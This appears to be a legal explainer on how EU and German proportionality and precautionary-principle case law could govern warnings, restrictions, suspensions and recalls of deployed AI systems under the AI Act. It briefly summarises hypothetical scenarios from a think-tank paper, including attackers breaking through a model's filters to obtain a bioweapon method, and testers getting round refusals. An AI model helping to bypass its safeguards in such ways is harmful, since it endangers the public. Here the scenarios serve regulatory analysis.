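# Proportionality tests for suspending or restricting a deployed AI system

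## The proportionality test and the measures it governs

A proportionality test is a set of questions a court asks about a public measure that restricts someone's freedom. Suppose a company's chatbot has told several users to combine two common medicines in doses that could kill them. The authority in charge can publish a warning, restrict the chatbot (for example, by ordering the company to block questions about medicines), suspend the whole service until the company has found the fault, or withdraw it from the market. Each successive step protects more people from the bad answers but does more harm to the company, which loses revenue, and to people who used the chatbot for harmless things and lose access to it. An authority in Europe has to choose among these steps by asking four questions, and a court reviewing the choice asks the same four.

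### The four questions

The authority must first have a legitimate aim, such as protecting users' lives. Shielding a local competitor does not qualify. The measure must then be suitable, which means that it can contribute to the aim, even if it does not solve the whole problem. Suspending the chatbot is suitable even if some users will find equally bad advice elsewhere, but a warning in a language that few of the users read is hardly suitable.

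Necessity means that no milder measure would achieve the aim equally well. Suppose that a filter on medicine questions would catch nine in ten of the dangerous answers. The filter is milder than a suspension, but it protects users less well, so it does not make the suspension unnecessary. The suspension can still fail on the fourth question, balancing, which lawyers also call proportionality in the strict sense and which compares the burden of the measure with its benefit. If the remaining tenth of the answers would very rarely hurt anyone, and a million people use the chatbot for their work, the burden of a full suspension may outweigh its benefit. Courts usually do this weighing in words, but an authority can also put numbers on the probability and size of a harm.

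German judges used proportionality in the nineteenth century to limit police power, and the jurist Fritz Fleiner later compared disproportionate policing to firing cannons at sparrows. The modern test owes a great deal to the *Apotheken-decision* (1958), known in English as the Pharmacy judgment. In it, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (the Bundesverfassungsgericht, or BVerfG) struck down a Bavarian statutory rule that allowed a new pharmacy only if the public interest called for one and it would not take too much trade from its neighbours. The court ranked restrictions on a trade in three levels. The lowest covers rules on how people carry on a trade they have already entered, and sensible considerations of the common good can justify these. The next covers personal requirements for entry, such as training. The highest covers conditions the applicant cannot influence, such as the number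 of pharmacies already in the town. The legislature must use the lowest level that works, and may move to the next only if it can show with high probability that the level below cannot deal with the danger.

The EU's own statement of the test is in *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union that lawyers call Fedesa after the animal-health federation that brought the case. In 1988 the Council, where ministers of the member states legislate, banned certain hormones in livestock farming. The federation and several drug companies argued that the ban was unworkable and would create a dangerous black market (suitability), that information and advice would calm consumers just as well (necessity), and that traders would suffer heavy losses (balancing). The court held that a ban on an economic activity must be appropriate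 and necessary for a legitimate objective, that the legislature must choose the least onerous measure when several are appropriate, and that the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aims.

They then upheld the ban. Inspectors had other ways to enforce it besides testing meat, and a partial authorisation would have required costly controls that might not work. The Council was entitled to think that a ban would protect health and remove trade barriers better than labels and consumer information could. The ban's objectives were important enough to justify even substantial losses for traders.

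Since 2009 the test has also had a written basis in Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Any limit on a Charter right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be proportionate. To be proportionate, it must be necessary and genuinely aim to serve a general interest that the Union recognises or to protect other people's rights. The Charter binds EU institutions, and national authorities when they implement EU law, including when they enforce the Union's rules on AI.

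### Burden of proof and intensity of review

The German and the European judges used similar words, yet a ban that survived in Luxembourg could have failed in Karlsruhe. One reason is the burden of proof. In the Pharmacy judgment it fell on the state, and for the top rung it was heavy, since only dangers that were "provable or highly probable" could justify such a restriction. In Fedesa the traders pointed to scientific evidence that the five hormones were safe, and the judges declined to examine it. National authorities disagreed about the dangers, and for the judges that disagreement was enough to keep a ban within the Council's discretion. (The precautionary principle, under which EU authorities may act against a risk before anyone has fully proved it, builds on a similar thought.)

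The other reason is the intensity of review. The Luxembourg judges would annul the ban only if it was "manifestly inappropriate" to its objective. Under this standard, known as manifest-error review, a court overturns a technical or political judgement only if it is plainly wrong. Formally, the authority still has to justify what it does, but in practice much of the burden moves to the challenger, who has to prove a plain mistake.

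The difference could decide the case of the medicine chatbot. Under strict review, the authority would need evidence that blocking medicine questions was not enough, such as tests in which users got round the filter. Under manifest-error review, it would need a defensible opinion that blocking was not enough, and the company would have to show that no reasonable authority could have held that opinion. The strictest German standard may not apply, because the judges wrote it for rules that shut qualified people out of an occupation altogether. Suspending one product is closer to a rule on how a business operates, unless that product is the whole business.

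How strictly courts apply the test also depends on who took the measure. *Proportionality in EU Law* (2017) distinguishes acts of the Union, which its courts normally strike down only if they are manifestly disproportionate, from acts of member states, for which they normally look for the least restrictive means. A national authority that suspends a chatbot can therefore expect harder questions about milder alternatives than the European Commission can.

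The judges in Fedesa explained their restraint by saying that the treaty had given the Council political responsibility for farm policy. Critics have objected to such restraint since the 1990s. According to Max-EuP 2012's *Principle of Proportionality*, an entry in an encyclopedia of European private law, they complain that the EU court neglects the balancing stage and protects individual rights too weakly. Fedesa gives them some support, because the judges dealt with balancing in a single sentence and did not quantify the losses or the benefit. But that case concerned general legislation. A court has less reason to hold back when it reviews an order against one named company, based on facts that the company knows better than the authority does.

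### A test that runs in two directions

A company that fights a suspension will rely on Article 16 of the Charter, which protects the freedom to conduct a business. Its users may also invoke Article 11, which protects freedom of expression and information. Because the suspension restricts these freedoms, the state must justify it.

A person affected by an AI system can also apply the proportionality test to the use of that system. If a welfare office uses software to select people for fraud checks, the restriction is the use of the software, and the freedom at stake is the private life of the people selected. The office must then show that the software can find fraud, that less intrusive checks would not find it equally well, and that the gain is worth the intrusion. If it cannot, it has to stop using the software. Doubt about how well a system works can therefore count against an authority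 both when it orders a company to switch off a product and when it wants to keep using a system of its own.

The proportionality test is harder to apply to the medicine chatbot because a private company runs it. A user it has harmed cannot simply demand a justification from the company as if it were a public authority. The user can argue that the state did too little to meet its duty to protect life and health, and ask a court for a harsher measure.

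Legislators sometimes consider the interests on both sides of a restriction. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, entered into force in August 2024. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended it in July 2026 and added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. In the preamble, the legislators conceded that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They weighed these freedoms against the rights of others under the Charter, including dignity, privacy and the rights of the child. They defended the ban as closely tailored because it leaves out cartoonish images and images to which the person has consented, and because a provider whose system has another purpose need only have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.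 This defence addresses necessity, but the preamble contains little on balancing beyond the statement that the interferences are proportionate.

### The measures, from a warning to a recall

The AI Act defines the two harshest measures, withdrawal and recall. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text, defines a withdrawal as any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall aims to return systems that customers already have to the provider, take them out of service or disable them. The Act defines none of the milder measures, including "restriction" and "suspension", so an authority has to spell out in its order what the company must limit and for how long.

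| Measure | What happens to the medicine chatbot | Main burden |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | It stays as it is, and users learn of the fault | Some loss of trust and custom |
| Restriction | The company blocks medicine questions, caps use or admits only certain users | Some users or functions drop out |
| Suspension | Nobody can use it until the halt ends | Everyone loses it for a time |
| Withdrawal | The company may not supply it any further | The company loses its market |
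| Recall | Firms that have built it into their own products lose it as well | Existing customers must replace it |

The order is a rule of thumb. A week's suspension may cost a company less than permanently losing its most popular feature, and a withdrawal that leaves existing customers alone may hurt them less than a suspension would. The definitions come from the law on physical goods, where stopping sales and collecting what people have already bought are separate tasks. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can do both at once. The definition of a recall also fits consumer chatbots badly, because it concerns systems supplied to "deployers", which excludes people who use AI for private purposes.

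An early list of graded responses made for AI models came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, addressed the companies that build the most capable models. They sorted the possible responses into five groups:

- restrictions on users, such as blocking some accounts or admitting only approved ones;
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour;
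- restrictions on capabilities or features, such as filtering outputs or limiting how far the model can act on its own;
- restrictions on uses, such as a ban on high-stakes applications or on access to other software;
- shutdown, which runs from removal from the market to destruction of the model.

A company can combine these measures, as two of the paper's invented scenarios show. In one, a company raises its cap on prompts per hour, and users then run the model as an autonomous agent in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the cap for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, and lifts it some months later. In the other, attackers use a leaked rival model to break through a company's filters and obtain, among other things, a method for making airborne rabies. The company considers keeping the service open for approved customers but removes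 all access because the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts. An authority assessing necessity would likewise reject the available milder measure because it would not work.

The paper also covers the harms of a shutdown, which belong in the proportionality test. A shutdown can break the products that other firms have built on a model, and in some industries this could itself cause deaths. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days, so few people had come to depend on either. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to pull a model once many applications relied on it, especially if competitors kept theirs running. Each month that an authority waits therefore adds to the harm a suspension would do, and that harm becomes harder to justify. The measures they list work only while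 the developer controls access, a large gap that they acknowledged, so they are of little use for models that anyone can download.

In 2023 all this was advice to companies. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a follow-up from the same group, presented the list as a spectrum of measures and added that companies need thresholds for using them, as well as continuous logging and monitoring. The EU then wrote part of the idea into law, and in 2026 the American suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models moved it from scenarios into practice.

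### What a provider must do and what an authority may order

The provider, meaning the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, has the first duty. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". It must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use the system. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate the causes and report to the authorities. Proportionality binds the provider less than it binds an authority, because a company that pulls its own product restricts its own freedom. Its contracts constrain it more than the Charter does, which is why O'Brien and colleagues advised companies to write such measures into their contracts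 in advance.

"High-risk" is a legal category. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include safety components of critical infrastructure, exam scoring, software that sorts job applications, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. A general chatbot does not fall into the category merely because some of its answers are dangerous.

If the provider does too little, the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products already on the market, can step in. The procedure in the European Commission's *Article 79* covers AI systems of every kind and runs as follows:

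1. The authority needs sufficient reason to consider that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It then evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If it finds a breach, it requires the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a set period of at most 15 working days.
3. If the operator does not do enough, the authority itself takes provisional measures. It can restrict or prohibit the system on its national market, withdraw it or recall it.
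4. It notifies the Commission and the other member states, and passes on the operator's arguments. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. For practices that the Act bans outright, the period is 30 days.

The sequence partly builds in the necessity test, because the operator gets a chance to fix the system before the authority acts. However, the article does not rank correction, withdrawal and recall, so the choice among them depends on the general principle of proportionality. The article also sets no deadline for the evaluation and does not provide for halting the system during it. The measures in step 3 are provisional only in the sense that other states and the Commission can still contest them.

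If someone objects, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified. The European Commission's *Article 81* gives it six months from the notification to decide, or 60 days for banned practices. If the measure is justified, every member state must take appropriate restrictive measures. Otherwise, the first state must lift its order. The Commission can thus extend one national authority's view of what is proportionate to the whole Union, or overturn it.

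Article 80 covers systems that a provider has wrongly classed as not high-risk. Article 83 covers formal faults in high-risk systems, such as a missing CE marking (the provider's sign of conformity) or missing technical documentation. The provider first gets time to correct the fault. If it persists, the authority must take "appropriate and proportionate measures", which can go as far as a recall. A recall over a missing document would be hard to defend if the system were otherwise safe.

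*Article 82* covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. The authority must require the operator to remove that risk, so compliance is no defence. Because the authority cannot point to a breach, it has to justify its order by the risk alone, and both the evidence and the proportionality balancing will matter more than in an ordinary case.

The AI Omnibus postponed some of these rules but not others. Article 20 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. The amendments did not change Articles 79 to 83, which have applied since 2 August 2026. As the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, dates that the amendments do not address stay the same. The authorities' powers therefore took effect well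 before most of the duties they are meant to enforce. Articles 82 and 83 concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that define this category are postponed, so they probably have little practical effect before December 2027. High-risk systems already on the market when the new dates arrive will mostly stay outside the Act, apart from its bans, until their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

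The European Union's amendments also moved the power to act on many chatbots to the AI Office, a department of the Commission. The AI Office supervises a chatbot if the same company or group developed both the chatbot and the general-purpose AI model beneath it (a model able to do many different tasks), with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement. For these chatbots, national authorities can only ask the AI Office to step in, and it must answer within four months. Before it finds a breach, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings and the measures it has in mind. It may instead accept commitments from the company and make them binding, a milder option than suspension. The Court of Justice can freely raise, lower or cancel a fine that the AI Office imposes. The amendments contain no such provision for an order to withdraw a system, so the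 Court may well apply the lighter kind of review to those orders.

If the medicine chatbot gave its dangerous answers in December 2026, and its maker had also built the underlying model, the case would go to the AI Office. The duties for high-risk systems would not yet apply, and the chatbot might never count as high-risk. To order a suspension under Article 79, the AI Office would need a breach of a rule already in force, such as one of the bans or a transparency duty. If there were none, it would have to use the Commission's separate powers over general-purpose AI models in Articles 90 to 94, or leave the case to authorities acting under other laws, such as data protection.

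## Banning antibiotics and pesticides before harm was proved

The precautionary principle lets EU authorities act before a risk is fully proved, and requires them to put health, safety and the environment ahead of economic interests. The EU's courts worked out its limits in disputes over animal feed, slimming drugs and pesticides. In each, the product was already on sale, companies depended on it, and the evidence of harm was incomplete. An authority that wants to restrict an AI system before it has hurt anyone would be in much the same position.

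### The ban on virginiamycin

For many years farmers mixed very low doses of antibiotics into animal feed because it made the animals grow faster and need less food to reach slaughter weight. Since the 1970s many scientists had warned that bacteria in the animals could become resistant to these drugs and pass the resistance on to humans, mainly through food. Doctors might then lose drugs they needed to treat dangerous diseases. In 1997 and 1998 the World Health Organization and other bodies recommended ending the practice, either immediately or gradually.

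Denmark banned one of the antibiotics, virginiamycin, without waiting for the rest of the EU. The Commission then asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition whether virginiamycin in feed threatened the value in human medicine of the streptogramins, the family of antibiotics it belongs to. The committee answered in July 1998 that the practice did "not constitute an immediate risk to public health in Denmark", as quoted in Segnana's *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the case. The committee sympathised with the Danes but found that their data did not justify a ban and that a full risk assessment was not yet possible. A Danish experiment on live rats also suggested that resistance could pass between bacteria in the gut.

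On 17 December 1998 the Council banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as feed additives throughout the EU, although nobody had yet proved that antibiotics in feed caused resistance in humans. It left four others on the market. Pfizer Animal Health, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court with the support of several farming associations. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the company argued that the institutions had tried to exclude every risk and had acted out of political expediency.

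Pfizer also asked the court to suspend the ban while the case ran. In June 1999 the president of the Court of First Instance (1999), now the General Court, refused, holding that economic interests could not outweigh the need to protect public health. The ban therefore stayed in force for the three years until the court upheld it in the Pfizer judgment of 11 September 2002.

### What the court demanded of a precautionary ban

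The judges first held that an authority can take a preventive measure only if the risk appears "adequately backed up by the scientific data available at the time". A "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning a conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified, is not enough. The authority does not need conclusive proof, because that would leave no uncertainty and so no need for precaution. The General Court repeated the "adequately backed up" formula sixteen years later in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018).

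A hazard is anything that can do harm, and antibiotics in feed were plainly a hazard. Risk in this sense also involves a probability. To establish a risk, the authority must describe how likely resistance is to reach patients and how serious that would be, in words if the data do not allow a figure.

An authority also may not insist on zero risk. Pfizer could not have proved that virginiamycin would never cause resistance, since nobody can prove that about any antibiotic. The authority may decide how much risk society should accept, a choice the judges left to the political institutions. Those institutions may consider how severe and widespread the harm would be, whether it could be reversed and whether it might appear only after a delay. The level of protection must be high, but it need not be the highest technically possible.

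This rule restrains authorities less than it seems to. By arguing that the harm would be severe and permanent, an authority can set its threshold so low that it can ban nearly as much as one that openly asks for zero risk. But it must name the danger and explain why even a small probability is too much.

Before choosing a measure, the authority must obtain a scientific assessment from competent, independent experts who are open about their work. The assessment should be as thorough as the urgency allows. Full research may take years, and the judges did not want the precautionary principle to be useless in the meantime, so an authority with incomplete data may either wait or act. Its experts must still give it enough information to understand the scientific dispute and its possible consequences.

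The judges applied this rule flexibly in a parallel case, the Court of First Instance's *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), which concerned bacitracin zinc, another of the four antibiotics. They upheld the ban even though the institutions had never asked the committee for an opinion on bacitracin zinc. Research on other antibiotics of the same class already pointed to a high risk of transfer, and the institutions had consistently excluded any additive that doctors also use as a medicine.

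In the case of virginiamycin, the Council went against the committee's opinion. The judges allowed this too, because scientists only advise the politically responsible institutions that make the decision. But the Council had to examine all the relevant aspects of the case carefully and impartially, including the reasoning behind the committee's opinion. Its reasons for departing from that opinion had to match it in scientific quality, and its only aim had to be protecting human health.

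The committee and the Council disagreed less than it may seem. The committee had denied that there was an immediate risk in Denmark, while the Council feared a slow loss of medicines across Europe. A finding about the present in one country does not settle whether that loss will happen. A court can check whether such reasoning is coherent without deciding which scientists are right.

The judges applied the rest of the proportionality test under the same manifest-error review as in Fedesa. Taking virginiamycin out of feed was suitable if it could help keep related medicines effective, even if the size of that effect was uncertain. On necessity, the judges counted in the Council's favour that it had left four antibiotics out of the ban and had not prohibited antibiotics in feed altogether. The court then weighed faster animal growth and a single producer's sales against the loss of drugs for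 dangerous diseases. It concluded that the ban was not disproportionate to the protection of human health.

### Evidence against a product that already has approval

A company whose product is already authorised can argue that the authority once examined it and found it good enough. The Court of First Instance dealt with that argument in November 2002 in Artegodan, a case about appetite suppressants such as phentermine and amfepramone. The Commission had ordered the withdrawal of the drugs' marketing authorisations. The court annulled those decisions because the Commission had lacked the power to take them. It also held that a change in the medical consensus about how well the drugs worked against obesity, without new data, did not justify a withdrawal.

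The judges in Artegodan also set the standard of proof that the General Court later used for pesticides. The burden of proof stays with the authority, which must produce "solid and convincing evidence" that reasonably raises doubts about the product, even if it does not settle the scientific uncertainty. A few careful laboratory tests that reveal an unexplained toxic effect could meet this standard, but a thousand worried letters from patients probably could not unless someone had investigated the concerns they raised.

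The Commission appealed, and the Court of Justice (2003) confirmed the annulment because the Commission had lacked the power to act. The Court did not need to rule on the standard of proof. Artegodan later sued for its losses. Salvatore (2017) explains in *An Illegitimate Decision to Withdraw Medicinal Products from the Market* that a withdrawal that breaches the principle of proportionality does not by itself entitle the company to compensation. A company can therefore win its case after several years and still bear the whole loss. It cannot count on early relief either, since Pfizer failed to have the antibiotic ban suspended.

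### The Commission's own conditions

In February 2000, between the antibiotic ban and the judgment on it, the Commission published guidelines for its own use of the principle in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). They are not legislation, but EU courts check whether an institution keeps to rules that it has announced, and the judges in Pfizer confirmed much of what the guidelines contain. In its announcement, the European Commission (2000) listed what a precautionary measure has to be:

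- proportionate to the level of protection that the authority has chosen;
- non-discriminatory in its application;
- consistent with similar measures that the authority has already taken;
- based on an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting;
- open to review in the light of new scientific data.

For consistency, the guidelines call for comparing an uncertain product with similar products, including those for which the data are complete. If regulators have complete data on one pesticide and have limited it to greenhouses, they need a reason to completely ban a similar one about which they know less.

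The examination of benefits and costs should include an economic analysis where appropriate and feasible. It also covers how well the options would work and whether the public would accept them. A society may choose to pay more to protect something it values, such as health or the environment.

A precautionary measure is provisional, but an authority may keep it for as long as the data remain incomplete or inconclusive and the risk seems too high to impose on society. That could be a very long time if nobody does the missing research, so the guidelines let the authority decide who must produce the evidence. For most products, consumers and their associations have to show the danger, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*. Under the precautionary principle, the authority may instead require the producer to prove that there is no danger, but it must decide this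 case by case. Since nobody can prove zero risk, the sensible reading is that the authority can demand tests but not proof of complete safety.

Where data are missing, the guidelines also allow an authority to assume the worst. The Commission acknowledged that combining several such assumptions exaggerates the real risk, but doing so gives some assurance that the authority has not underestimated it. The exaggeration can be large. Suppose harm occurs only if three independent things go wrong, and the probability of each is one in ten on the best estimate but one in two on the worst-case assumption. The combined probability is then one in a thousand using the best estimates and one in eight using the worst-case assumptions. An authority that reports only the second figure overstates the risk more than a hundredfold, so it should say which of its numbers are estimates and which are assumptions.

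### Restricting neonicotinoids before the field trials

On 17 May 2018 the General Court decided two disputes about pesticides that the EU had already approved. Bayer and Syngenta, which lost their dispute, made clothianidin, imidacloprid and thiamethoxam, neonicotinoid insecticides that can spread through the whole plant. In 2008 and 2009 misuse of products containing them led to the loss of honeybee colonies in several countries, and some governments restricted them. In March 2012 two studies in *Science* concluded that ordinary levels of two of the substances could considerably affect the stability and survival of bee colonies.

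The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on such questions, found that the concentrations in the experiments were higher than those normally present in nectar, and it called for more research. In January 2013, after a broader assessment, it reported a high acute risk to bees from several uses, for example through the dust that drifts off when farmers sow treated maize. It also listed many questions it lacked the data to answer. In May 2013 the Commission banned the substances on around 100 crops, including rapeseed, soya, sunflowers and maize, with exceptions for greenhouses and for spraying after flowering. It restricted their use on cereals and banned all use by non-professionals.

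A company that wants a pesticide approved in the EU must prove that it meets the legal criteria. But if the Commission wants to change an approval before it expires, it must prove that the pesticide no longer meets them. The General Court held that evidence of the kind described in Artegodan was enough to prove this. Because the rules on bees had become much stricter since the original approvals, the Commission could rely on the fact that the old studies had not covered all the ways bees come into contact with the substances.

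The judges required less evidence to open a review than to change an approval. New studies that raise concerns are enough to open a review, even if the doubt is fairly small, because the review is meant to find out whether the concern is justified. Old findings, unfounded suppositions and political reasons detached from science are not enough. The Commission can restrict the product only if it concludes at the end of the review that the product no longer meets the approval criteria.

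The companies wanted the Commission to wait. EFSA had relied mainly on laboratory tests because there were no agreed methods yet for the field trials that the new rules required. The judges calculated that the new test guidance would have taken at least two years and the trials up to two more. Even if the companies had started from the draft guidance, the delay would have been two and a half to three years. The judges conceded that field trials might have dispelled some of the concerns, so the Commission was perhaps restricting certain uses because of risks that did not exist. They still upheld its decision not to wait, because the possibility that a measure may later prove too strict is inherent in the precautionary principle.

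For the same reason, the companies had no right to delay the measure while they filled the gaps themselves. They had 35 days to study EFSA's findings, counted from when they received a preliminary version just before Christmas. Bayer submitted a further study of 1,000 pages on the day the comment period ended, and the Commission was entitled to have its own staff review it rather than send it to EFSA. The judges noted in the Commission's favour that it had committed to start reviewing new scientific information within two years.

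### How the judges tested the restrictions

The companies argued that the restrictions were unsuitable because they might harm the bees they were meant to protect. They said farmers would return to older products that need higher doses and are often sprayed over the leaves. The judges agreed that the Commission had to expect some of this. But the study the companies had commissioned dealt mainly with economic losses, and its environmental part covered carbon emissions, not bees. Germany, France, Italy and Slovenia had already suspended certain uses for several years and had not reported any environmental harm. Syngenta objected that "if one does not look one will not find". That is a fair criticism of the evidence, but the judges held that the Commission could rely on the four governments' silence after months of meetings with them.

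On necessity the companies proposed several milder measures, and the Commission had an answer to each:

| Milder measure | Why the Commission could reject it |
|---|---|
| Monitoring programmes | They collect data about risks and do not prevent them; few countries had set them up |
| Labels and instructions | Users may ignore them, and compliance is hard to check |
| Filters on sowing machines | Some of the finest dust still escaped in an Italian research programme |
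| Deflectors on sowing machines | EFSA could not rule out significant exposure even with them |

Filters and deflectors also do not reduce residues in nectar and pollen. The judges concluded that the restrictions did not manifestly exceed what was necessary.

The judges were more generous to the Commission over the ban on indoor use by non-professionals, although they accepted that correct indoor use was unlikely to endanger bees. Bayer said a survey showed that some 80% of people always or mostly read pesticide labels, but the judges checked the survey and found that the figure was 66%. Since the other third read them only sometimes or never, some people would probably use an indoor product outdoors, and a complete ban gave more certainty than relying on people to follow the instructions.

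The rule against hypothetical risk led the judges to reject one of the Commission's two arguments for banning most spraying on leaves. EFSA had not assessed this use, but the Commission assumed that the danger was similar. It argued that the substances travel down from the leaves through the plant and into the pollen, but it had only one original study, on a different and less toxic neonicotinoid, and the judges found that insufficient. They accepted the other argument, that some of the spray lands on the soil and the roots take it up. An authority may therefore extend a measure to untested uses if it can show why they should carry a similar risk.

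The judges held that environmental protection takes precedence over economic considerations and can justify even substantial losses for some traders. They pointed to the importance of bees, which pollinate 71 of the roughly 100 crop species that provide 90% of the world's food. They did not carry out the balancing as a separate step, and they did not compare the value of this pollination with the farmers' losses or ask how much of it the restrictions would save.

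*Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids* (Bozzini and Stokes, 2018) accurately calls this a precautionary approach to evidence. The companies had to show that the Commission's account of the facts was implausible, while the Commission needed only well-founded doubts. The Court of Justice rejected Bayer's appeal on 6 May 2021.

### Fipronil and the missing assessment

BASF, which makes the insecticide fipronil, had more success on the same day. The Commission had restricted fipronil in 2013, also to protect bees, and the same court annulled most of the measure because the Commission had imposed it without first assessing its impact, according to the General Court of the European Union's *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018). The Commission's own guidelines required it to examine the benefits and costs of action and of inaction. The court found that it had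 never made that comparison and had therefore breached the precautionary principle, as Smith (2018) reported in *Bayer assessing legal options after EU court upholds neonicotinoid restrictions*.

The Commission's assessment for the neonicotinoids was modest, consisting mainly of a note of 21 January 2013 to the responsible commissioner. An annex summarised the industry's study of how a ban would affect the economy, jobs and the environment. It also recorded that the European Parliament was about to discuss a study recommending a total ban, and that the Commission had no complete overview of the alternative products. The judges accepted this assessment because the guidelines prescribe no particular format and a precise calculation will usually be impossible, since an authority that knew all the consequences would not need the precautionary principle. The Commission only had to find out the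 likely effects of acting and of not acting, and take them into account.

The outcomes differed because the Commission had made this comparison for the neonicotinoids but not for fipronil. BASF could therefore win without fipronil being any safer. The duty is easy to meet, and it may not improve many decisions if a summary of the manufacturers' own study is enough. But it makes an authority consider the burdens its measure will impose before it acts, and it gives a court something definite to check even when the judges cannot assess the science.

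The court annulled only Articles 1, 3 and 4 of the regulation and dismissed the rest of the action, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2018). Agence Europe's *General Court stresses principle of precaution to justify restrictions* reported that the rest concerned the sale of treated seeds, which BASF could not challenge because it does not sell them itself. The judgment came nearly five years after the measure, too late to matter much to the market. Nothing changed for farmers, because BASF had already decided not to renew the approval of fipronil for treating seeds, according to Agri-Pulse's *European court backs neonicotinoid restrictions*.

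### An AI failure that nobody has seen

Suppose the AI Office fears that a newly released model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, though nobody is known to have used a model in this way. A general argument that models are becoming more capable and that one will eventually help a terrorist would probably count as conjecture. The AI Office would need tests of this model, or of closely related models that work in the same way. Biologists might find that the model correctly solves the steps at which beginners usually fail, and testers might show that users can get round its refusals. The AI Office would then have something like the rat experiment in Pfizer, which showed no harm to any patient but supported one link in the chain of events that could lead to such harm. It is an open question whether regulators can always obtain such evidence for an unprecedented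 failure.

If the court treated AI models as it treated pesticides, the AI Office could open an investigation on much weaker evidence than it would need to suspend a model. Before restricting the model, it would have to say what probability of an epidemic it considers unacceptable. It could set that level very low, because an epidemic would be severe and irreversible. It could still act if its scientific advisers saw no immediate danger, but it would have to answer their reasoning with arguments of the same quality.

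The provider would probably offer to filter questions about viruses. The AI Office could reject this, as the Commission rejected the dust filters, if tests showed that the remaining danger was too great. The AI Office would find it harder to reject a restriction that blocked the model only for biology, or one that limited its biological functions to approved laboratories. Such a restriction resembles the exception for greenhouses, where the pesticides stayed in use because bees were unlikely to be exposed to them.

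The AI Office would also need a written comparison of acting and not acting, even a short one. It should cover the researchers and businesses that would lose the model, and where they would go. If most of them moved to a rival with weaker safeguards, a suspension could increase the danger. The pesticide companies made a similar argument, that older sprays would harm more bees, and lost partly because they had not studied the effect on bees. A provider that could show where its users went during an earlier outage would have a stronger case. If the rival's model had done equally badly in the same tests, the AI Office would have to treat it the same way or explain the difference.

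The comparison with pesticides is weakest on the product's legal status. Feed additives, pesticides and medicines need approval before sale, so the authority only had to raise well-founded doubts about whether the product still met the conditions for approval. The EU does not require such approval for a general-purpose AI model, and reasonable doubt might not be enough for the AI Office to use its powers under the AI Act.

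The judges let the Commission act without field trials because the trials would have taken years, and they accepted a review starting within two years. Some tests of an AI model, however, take only days, and its provider may replace the model several times in two years. If a decisive test would take a week, an authority that suspends the model for months without running it can hardly claim that it had no time to gather evidence. A restriction on a model should therefore be reviewed after weeks or months, and the order should specify which test results would end the restriction.

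## Nuclear plants in Germany and the risk that may remain

The judges who upheld the antibiotic ban left political institutions to decide how much risk society should accept. German judges had faced the same question about nuclear reactors more than twenty years earlier. A meltdown could kill many people and make a region uninhabitable, and no engineer can prove that one will never happen. A law that required such proof would have closed every reactor, so Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had to decide what the law could require instead. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, German courts also had to decide who may change that standard, and on what evidence.

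### The Kalkar decision

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) concerned a fast-breeder reactor, a type that produces plutonium for use as nuclear fuel. In December 1972 the authorities issued a first partial construction permit for the reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. A local court rejected the claim, but a higher administrative court thought parliament should have written more specific rules for such a dangerous technology and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

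The court first held that only parliament may decide whether to permit nuclear power. It based its safety requirements on the state's duty to protect life and health, which Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, guarantees. This duty covers dangers that others create, and the European Convention on Human Rights contains comparable duties. In nuclear law, even a remote probability of harm triggers the duty because the harm could be so severe, as Wieland explains in *Verfassungsfragen der Energiewende*, a lecture on the constitutional questions raised by Germany's energy transition. A state that licenses a reactor also shares responsibility for the danger.

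To meet this duty, the law has to demand the best possible precaution. The judges compared three standards that a statute can use. The first is generally recognised technical rules, which most practitioners accept but which lag behind new technology. The second is the state of the art, which does not depend on general recognition. The third, used in the Atomic Energy Act, went further and required every precaution necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge. Under this standard, if researchers discover a new way a cooling pipe can crack, the operator must guard against it even if no engineering handbook mentions it yet.

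The Act did not permit any damage from a reactor, but it allowed a licence even though nobody could rule out future damage with absolute certainty. In *A Farewell to Residual Risk* (2012), a legal analysis written after Fukushima, Kersten describes this as the line between risks that the state must prevent and "inescapable residual risks" that citizens must tolerate. A year after Kalkar, the same court defined this line in a case about another reactor. According to Wieland, it held that the authorities may license a plant only if science and technology practically exclude an accident that would violate the right to life or health.

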